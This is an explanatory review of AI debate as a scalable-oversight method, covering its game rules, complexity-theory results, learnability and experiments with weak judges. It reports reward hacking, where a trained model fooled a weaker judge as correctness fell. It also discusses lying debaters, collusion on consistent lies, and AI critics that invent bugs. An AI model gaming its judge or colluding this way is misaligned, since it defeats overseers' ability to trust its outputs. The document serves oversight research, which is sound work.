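# Whether AI debate can surface arguments a human judge could not find alone

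## What debate asks of a judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers train the debaters by rewarding the one the judge favours. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of a line of research called scalable oversight, which looks for ways that a weaker overseer can reliably supervise a stronger system. Debate aims to produce better verdicts than the judge would reach alone, which is known as amplification. Each debater gains by finding what the judge has overlooked, so proponents hope the contest will bring out considerations that the judge can check but would not have found.

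### Why rating the output directly breaks down

When a task has no answer key, developers usually train a model on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. This works as long as people can recognise good work. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person could not operate the robot's joints but can see whether it landed. The method can fail when an output is too complicated for the rater to understand or contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

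*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists the main reasons a rater might fail. The question may need expertise the rater lacks, such as the knowledge of both medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. It may need more computation than a person can manage, as with designing the best transit system for a city. Or the rater's biases may get in the way. An AI system's competence at one task is also a poor guide to its competence at another. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that current systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

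When a rater cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on its rewards teaches a model to sound truthful. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind with an AI model as the rater, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solution. The weaker model could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. Once the trained model passed that level, which happened early, the reward kept rising, but the weaker model's verdicts tracked correctness less and less, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of training, and a developer without those answers would have seen only the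 rising reward.

### The game

Irving and colleagues set out debate as a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

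The judge's instructions might be to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing". The debaters argue to produce a training signal, so once training is over, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

In the running example, two debaters answer the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, believing that no further statement would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because a judge who felt sure after Bob's opening answer would have forgotten about the passport. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska.

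These rules keep a debate short. The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, and no judge could read it all. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters play optimally, each always takes the branch that gives it the best chance of winning, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the branches nobody explored.

The analogy for debate comes from the board game Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, recommends a move. A weaker player cannot judge the recommendation. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two can play on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play can form a reasonable view of which is better without being able to say which moves were good. Irving and colleagues support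 the analogy with a result from complexity theory: if both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited computing time can settle a far wider class of problems than it could by checking answers directly.

The analogy with Go is weakest at the end of the game, because the rules of Go determine the score of a finished board, while a fallible judge has to assess the statement that ends an argument. Irving and colleagues therefore base the proposal on a claim about both judges and debaters, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they leave it to experiments to test whether this holds in a given setting.

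Many recent experiments use a lopsided form of debate in which one debater produces an answer and the other, the critic, only assesses it. In the Google DeepMind work, the judge votes eight times on each solution. The debater that wrote the solution receives the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the answer as well as attack it, so that neither debater has to defend a position it would reject.

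### Three kinds of advantage over a judge

A debater can have an advantage over a judge through information the judge lacks, more computing time, or ideas and concepts the judge does not have. The case for debate depends most on the advantage in ideas, but most of the early evidence concerns information.

In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything that could be argued about in words, so Irving and colleagues replaced a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". Their debaters saw a complete image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used the same kind of information gap with human participants, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction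 story that the judge had not, and they could quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine.

The questions about those stories also show how having more time can be an advantage. They came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text but every reader got right with no time limit. The hurried readers had the right text and needed more time to read it, not a new concept.

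An advantage in ideas is harder to set up in an experiment and harder for the judge to overcome. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, ruling on whether a certain construction is unique. If both debaters accept the premises, the judge can see that the conclusion follows from them without knowing what the words mean. But much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to such mechanical steps. A good argument may also depend on a method the judge has never met. A judge who does not understand how probabilities combine may be unable to weigh several pieces of uncertain evidence. A debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

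Debate's success with hidden information is weak evidence that it can help a judge with unfamiliar ideas. A judge who has not read the story is missing a passage, and would probably have seen its importance on reading it. The debater supplies the passage, and the software confirms that the quotation is genuine. No one can confirm an unfamiliar idea in that way. The judge has to work out whether the idea is sound, and may not be able to. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion.

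Later work gives this doubt some support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argued that a proper test needs debaters who are stronger than the judge in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They ran debates on nine tasks, some of which hid text from the judge. When judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Elasky and colleagues think this pattern suggests that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking.

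Researchers have tried other stand-ins, such as giving only the debaters tools or extra reasoning steps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and conclude that each is an imperfect proxy. Their own experiments pair a strong model with lay people and with weaker models on specialist topics such as mirror-image molecules. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but the strong model and the judges differ in knowledge, computing power and ideas all at once, so we can't tell from a gain which difference the debate made up for.

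### What "beyond the judge" has to mean

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the hope most clearly, saying that a strong enough judge "could follow along with arguments the judge could not come up with". Testing this requires a definition of "could not". Taken literally, the phrase is almost never true, because anyone who wrote out every possible text would eventually write any given argument. It makes sense only relative to a limit on time and resources. In a workable test, researchers specify a kind of judge and give people of that kind the same source material and tools as the debaters, along with a stated, generous amount of time. An argument is beyond the judge if these people earnestly look for considerations relevant to the question and do not find it. The QuALITY stories do not meet this standard, since a judge with the text and enough time finds the passage. The passport in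 the vacation example probably does not either. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the method, describes it as a flaw that "had not occurred to us", but most travellers would think of it before long.

The judge must also be able to check the argument, not just feel convinced by it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Suppose a model asserts that a conference schedule satisfies all of its J requirements, and the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule violates any requirement, this check exposes the violation with probability at least 1/J. A fluent explanation of why the schedule works gives no such assurance. Few questions people would want to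 debate allow checks this exact, so experimenters use a rougher measure, whether judges reach the right verdict more often.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate should be compared with what the judge would have achieved without it. The simplest baseline is the judge alone, given only the question and the candidate answers. Carro and colleagues make this comparison by asking each judge for a verdict before and after the debate, which distinguishes what the judge learned during the debate from what the judge already knew.

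A judge with more time is a more demanding comparison. If an extra hour of thought would have helped the judge as much, the debate saved effort but surfaced nothing the judge could not have found alone. For AI judges, the equivalent is more computation. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues cites a finding that on reasoning tasks, debate did no better than a majority vote over the same number of model responses. In that work, the models debated to improve their own answers and there was no weaker judge, so the finding is relevant here only as a reason to control for computation.

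Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and may write twice as much per turn as a debater so that the judge reads a similar amount in both conditions. Debate's lead over consultancy indicates the value of an opponent, but consultancy is easy to beat. The 2024 study calls it a weak baseline because the consultant is so often assigned the wrong answer, and adds a version in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues add one element at a time. The judge first sees only a proposed answer, then its author's defence as well, and then a critic's response, so the last step isolates what the critic adds.

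Even a clear win over all of these would be indirect evidence that a debate had surfaced a new argument, because a judge can improve for other reasons. The dishonest side may lie badly. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 act as consultant, judges picked the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to notice. The mere presence of an opponent may also help. Debaters in the same study quoted less of the story per round than consultants did, yet their judges were more accurate, and the researchers suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed rival fails to refute it. That is a real benefit of debate, but the judge may have met no unfamiliar argument. A judge could also score better by siding with a more accurate critic without checking anything. In two of the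 five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges did treat the critic's objection as testimony to summarise, but the critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and debate brought no gain.

A judge can also reach the wrong verdict after a good argument has surfaced, so accuracy can understate what debate brings out. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. For more direct evidence, experimenters could ask judges to list the relevant considerations before the debate, check whether the decisive one was on the list, and test whether deleting it from the transcript changes the verdict.

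### Two claims that can fail separately

The case for debate combines two claims. The first is that search over arguments finds ones the judge could not find alone. Search here means considering many possible arguments, through sampling or training, and presenting those most likely to win. The second claim is that the winning arguments are the true ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) makes this second claim measurable by proposing to grade a debate design on the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) similarly scores a method by how far it favours truth-telling over deception.

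If truth won but debaters found only arguments the judge could have found alone, debate would be safe but would only save the judge some time. It would be worse if debaters searched well beyond the judge's reach and the judge could not tell good arguments from bad, because they would turn up persuasive errors that the judge would never have met alone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that can make judgment better or worse. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias becomes less biased, but if the judge welcomes confirmation, the debaters are trained to supply it. The paper suggests, as an intuition only, that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, and leaves open whether people are above it.

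## Why checking an argument can be easier than finding one

Irving and colleagues drew their result about optimal play from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. The result makes precise, for an idealised debate, the claim that search can find arguments the judge could not find alone. In this debate, the judge is a program with limited running time and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

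### Finding and checking

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the running time grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. P is the class of problems that meet this standard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors, which is hard to do but easy to check by multiplying the factors together.

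In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example. A Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can verify it by checking that each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

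When an answer is easier to check than to find, a limited judge gains a great deal from a stronger helper without having to trust it, because the helper searches for evidence and the judge checks it. If H is the judge's checking procedure, q the question and x the helper's evidence, the answer is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that H accepts some x.

A single helper is much less useful when the answer is no. Suppose it reports that no such group of 300 exists. No list of names can show this, and nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that always would. It is similarly hard to show that something is the best. A helper that recommends Alaska can describe its merits, but the judge cannot check that every other destination is worse.

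### What an opponent adds

An opponent lets the judge test a claim about all the alternatives by looking at just one of them. Suppose Alice names a destination and Bob may reply with any other. A judge who can compare two destinations can then find the best one, because if Alice names anything less than the best, Bob names something better and wins. Alice's claim holds when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that there is a move x such that for every reply y, the judge sides with Alice. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every", and may let the same judge settle harder questions.

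| Moves in the debate | Condition for a "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None: the judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | the same, with more moves for larger questions | PSPACE |

PSPACE, at the bottom of the table, is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

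A small case shows why the judge can read so little. Suppose a debate has four moves (Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob) with ten options for each. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible lines of play, and the judge would rule for Alice or for Bob at the end of each. To find out who should win, work backwards:

- Alice's second move is safe if the judge would side with Alice after all ten of Bob's final replies.
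- Alice can answer Bob's first reply if at least one of the ten possible second moves is safe.
- Alice's opening wins if Alice can answer all ten of Bob's first replies.

Alice's claim is true if at least one of the ten openings wins. A complete written proof would have to cover 100 lines of play, because it must answer each of Bob's ten first replies and then allow for ten final replies to each answer. The judge reads only one line. If the claim is true and Alice plays optimally, that line ends in her favour whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, Bob can beat every opening, and will if he plays optimally. So when both play optimally, the judge's ruling on one line matches the result for the whole tree. With 20 moves, the game would have 10²⁰ possible lines, and the judge would still read only one line of 20 moves.

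Debates of this kind can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. They can't settle any others, because a computer can work out the winner by going through the possible lines of debate one at a time. It has to remember only the current line and a running result for each move, so it uses little memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. Debates can settle every problem in PSPACE because Alice and Bob can turn any long computation that uses little memory into a debate. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her overall claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until a single step remains, which the judge checks. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100 halvings. Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal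 play gives the right answer.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate can make a claim easier to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her count for the upper half must be wrong. If she gives any other figure, her count for the lower half is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number. This gives the judge good reason to reject Alice's total, but doesn't prove what the correct total is. When Alice tells the truth, the judge's confidence depends entirely on the assumption that Bob would have found a false count if there had been one.

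A judge can also reach PSPACE without an opponent. In an interactive proof, the judge puts randomly chosen questions to a single untrusted prover, and the class of problems such proofs can settle, IP, equals PSPACE. But as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out, the proof of this equality does not relativise. It fails if the prover and the judge can both consult a black box. The halving argument for debate still works in that case, because the judge can consult the box at the one disputed step. That is a reason to prefer an opponent when the final check is a human judgement that nobody can write out as a formula.

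### A test with handwritten digits

In their 2018 experiment with hidden images of digits, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on six (or four) randomly chosen bright pixels per image and did not train it further during the debates. Two debaters each began by naming a digit, one true and one false, and then took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

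The debaters were search programs. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge's actual scores, which brought their play close to optimal. The dishonest debater could also try all nine false digits on every image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for that debater if any of the nine succeeded.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar need not name a digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
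|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The right-hand column gives the main result, but the comparison with the judge alone is uneven, because the judge alone has to choose among ten digits rather than two. The middle column is a closer match because the judge again picks from all ten digits, and the liar wins if the pick is wrong. Debate still improved accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The gain almost vanished when there were four pixels and the honest debater had to move first, with accuracy of 51.0% against 48.2% for random pixels.

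Well-chosen evidence can make a weak judge more accurate even when an opponent trying to mislead the judge picks half of it. We can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent, because the experiment had no condition in which an honest helper chose all the pixels. The judge also lacked evidence rather than ideas, and the debaters couldn't fake pixels.

The liars won mostly with a few kinds of lie, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their own rules were to blame. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not make the best argument against an 8, which was to point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

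Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per game but could describe as many as they liked. If Alice described a pixel falsely, Bob could reveal it and win, so if he didn't reveal it, he in effect conceded that her description was true. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, but they reported no formal results.

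### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how far a judge can rely on such spot checks. The Debate Query Complexity, DQC(f), of a yes-or-no question f about an n-bit input is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, from the input and the debate transcript together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest side plays well. The total length of the transcript does not count.

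Their basic technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Hence

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3.

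For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits.

For harder questions, Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the computation the judge would have made to decide it, and Bob points to a mistake. The judge checks that one step and does not have to follow the rest of the debate. This leads to the paper's main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }.

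A debate judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed advice string of polynomial length for each input size. Efficient debates can't settle questions outside this class, so a judge who can settle a question by efficient debate can do so by reading only that many bits.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. The value of each bit determines which of two places the judge looks next, so a judge who reads only a few bits has only a few places it could ever look. Choosing at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most three bits, even if the judge may err a third of the time.

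The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the lower limit, and O(log n) allows a constant multiplier. If the judge's own computation would take n³ gates, cross-examination needs about 63 bits. That is still very few, but the number of bits is a poor measure of a person's effort. The judge in the theorem knows the whole circuit, so three bits are enough to check a gate. A person checking one sentence of a legal argument may have to read much of the case to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models scale in a similar way.

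### What the theorems assume

All of these results depend on the debaters having unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can pick the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. In cross-examination, he has to find one bad gate among perhaps a million. If neither debater can find the error, the method fails. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and researchers have since designed other protocols for debaters with limited computing power.

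The results also depend on optimal play. In the debate with 10,000 lines, suppose that Alice's claim is true but Alice's second move is unsafe, because one of Bob's ten final replies can exploit it. The judge rejects the true claim if Bob finds that reply, but a Bob who picks at random will miss it nine times out of ten. The judge sees four plausible moves in either case. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost optimally will also be almost honest, but admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

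The halving method works on a computation in which each step determines the next, so random events cause trouble even for perfect players. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose outcomes that are each believable but would almost never occur together, such as a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. No single step is wrong, so Bob has no error to point to. Bob can sometimes expose the trick with a summary figure, such as the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a suitable figure always exists.

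The assumption about the judge is harder to relax. The theorem assumes a judge who is chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake. In practice, we have to use the human judges we have, and optimal play leads to whatever answer their rulings imply, true or not. A few bad rulings can be enough to change that answer. In the four-move debate, Alice's winning strategy covers 100 lines. If the judge misjudges each line independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that all 100 rulings are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Otherwise, the judge wrongly sides with Bob on at least one line, and an optimal Bob will steer towards it. The digit experiment had this problem on a small scale. Even with nearly optimal debaters, the liar won on 11% of the images with six pixels.

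Finally, debate's formal advantage over a judge working alone depends on P and PSPACE being different, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all of these questions without help. The stronger claim that P differs from NP was also still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. AI systems have recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard NP problem in logic takes exponential time to solve, and proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raising it to 96% after the second. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could follow soon. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) is less hopeful, because the new proof offers no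 technique for separating the traditional classes.

The practical case for debate depends on whether debaters can find things that a particular judge can't, on the questions that actually come up. It doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, because these classes describe how the worst cases behave as inputs grow without limit. As Computational Complexity notes, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or P and NP could differ while existing programs handle the problems people care about well.

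### Whether debaters can learn to win

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that AI's advantage over people will be mainly computational. AI systems are physical computers, and most theorists expect that no physical computer can efficiently solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to do so, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. On this view, the earlier theorems prove that a winning strategy exists for the true answer but leave out training, and there may be no learner that can find that strategy.

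In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of T questions. For each question, one debater (the Proposer) gives an answer and argues for it, and the other (the Responder) argues against it. The judge then makes a decision, which the debaters see, but they never see the correct answer. At first, they also don't know the judge's rule, only a set of rules that includes it. Each wrong answer from the Proposer counts as a mistake.

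The usual objective, losing as few debates as possible, can go badly wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the Proposer has two arguments available. If it uses the conclusive argument, the judge rules correctly whatever the Responder says. If it uses the inconclusive one, the Responder's reply decides the ruling. In the worst case, the Proposer gives the right answer with the conclusive argument every time, and the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every way of responding therefore has the same worst case, even always agreeing with the Proposer. But the Proposer has a one-in-four chance of beginning with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the Responder always agrees, the judge accepts that answer, and the Proposer, having won, repeats it in every later round. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4.

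Lechner and colleagues suggest minimising regret instead, which means ignoring the rounds that the Responder could not have won. A Responder that always contradicts the Proposer then has zero regret, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

In their second example, even a bound on regret does not prevent avoidable mistakes. The judge always rules correctly on one special question. On all the others, the right answer is 0, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments is conclusive, so it can lose half of those debates while giving the right answer. Its worst-case regret over T rounds is therefore T/2, and it stays at T/2 even if the Proposer always answers the special question at random. If the special question came up in every round, this Proposer would get half of its answers wrong. Two debaters who cooperate to learn the truth would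 make at most one mistake, because the first ruling tells them the answer.

The paper's claim that learning is impossible for adversarial debaters in this example is too strong. A Proposer that remembered the judge's first ruling would have the same worst-case regret and stop making mistakes. The example shows that a Proposer can minimise worst-case regret and still keep making mistakes, but it doesn't show that competition causes this failure.

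Cooperation between debaters has its own safety problem. Lechner and colleagues assume that cooperating debaters both try to make as few mistakes as possible, but nobody in the model can observe the mistakes, so a developer could not simply reward the debaters for avoiding them. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided against it. Without an independent test of honesty, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

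The last group of results concerns judges who sometimes rule wrongly. For each set of possible judging rules, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters makes in the worst case when the judge never errs. If the judge gets k rounds wrong, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. They also give a randomised strategy that never does much worse, making at most 16kd mistakes on average.

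The proof uses a claim that is either false, or true and proved by exactly one of 4d possible arguments. The debaters can try two arguments per round. If the judge is reliable, they have tried them all after 2d rounds, and they make only d mistakes by alternating between the two answers. If the judge may reject the valid argument up to k times, a single rejection no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try each one more than k times. When d is 10, a judge who errs in one round out of a hundred can cause wrong answers in roughly one round out of ten. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels shown to the learner are correct, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels.

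Frequent errors by the judge can make learning impossible. In one example, the answer is the same for every question, and a reliable judge rules correctly on three quarters of randomly chosen arguments. Debaters who follow the majority of past rulings make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge also misjudges a third of the rounds at random, always in favour of the wrong answer, only half of the rulings are correct, so they carry no information and the debaters can do no better than guess. Lechner and colleagues prove these results only for cooperating debaters, so the effect of the same judging errors when debaters compete is still unknown.

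## Which arguments people can check but could not find

The theorems treat checking as a single operation that the judge always performs correctly. For a human judge, some kinds of argument are harder to check than others. Counterexamples are usually the easiest, followed in rough order by quotations, formal proofs, long informal arguments, new concepts and expert intuitions.

### Counterexamples and worked solutions

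A judge can check a counterexample by working through one case. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code tested whether a file's full path began with those characters. An AI critic objected that files in a similarly named folder would also pass. The path of a file in /safedir2 begins with the right characters, but the file is outside /safedir. The judge has to know what the function is for and compare two names, but doesn't have to think of the counterexample.

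A worked solution is easy to check if the problem states what a solution must satisfy, as with the prime factors of a large number.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested how often people miss bugs that someone else can point out. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

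The reviewers might still have been able to find the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed so many mainly because they made fewer comments than the AI critics. They think gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least. More patient reviewers would probably have done better.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. This comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because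 the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

AI critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, reports that invented bugs sometimes led trainers to make mistakes. But people could filter out some of the invented bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts often deleted comments, and the edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false or trivial complaints.

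Searching over critiques exposed a trade-off. For each answer, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + b × number of passages criticised.

Raising the bonus b favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training. They also tested only short pieces of code and did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, where a critic may have no single place to point.

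### Quotations

To check a quotation, a judge has to confirm that it is genuine, read it in context and see why it matters. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and a critic objects that the setting is a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who has heard of Minecraft can confirm the objection by reading the last line.

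Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, measured how many flaws people found in such summaries with and without AI critiques. An AI model wrote some, and people wrote the others, either honestly or with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. The reviewers had the full text and no time limit, and half of them also saw up to eight AI critiques. The models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so the results are weak evidence of what current critics can do.

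| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The people who wrote the misleading summaries decided which critiques were valid. The share of invalid critiques was about the same with or without help, but assisted reviewers wrote more critiques. That works out to about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.2 without.

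This experiment comes closer than the code experiment to showing that people can recognise flaws they could not find, because the reviewers had no time limit. But Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, so they probably missed some flaws for lack of effort. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof states every step in a language that a computer can check. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid argument, however persuasive. People still have to decide whether to trust the program and whether the formal statement means what they intended.

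The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that an argument can be much easier to check than to understand. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

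The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The certification answered four questions:

- **Is the statement right?** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
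- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

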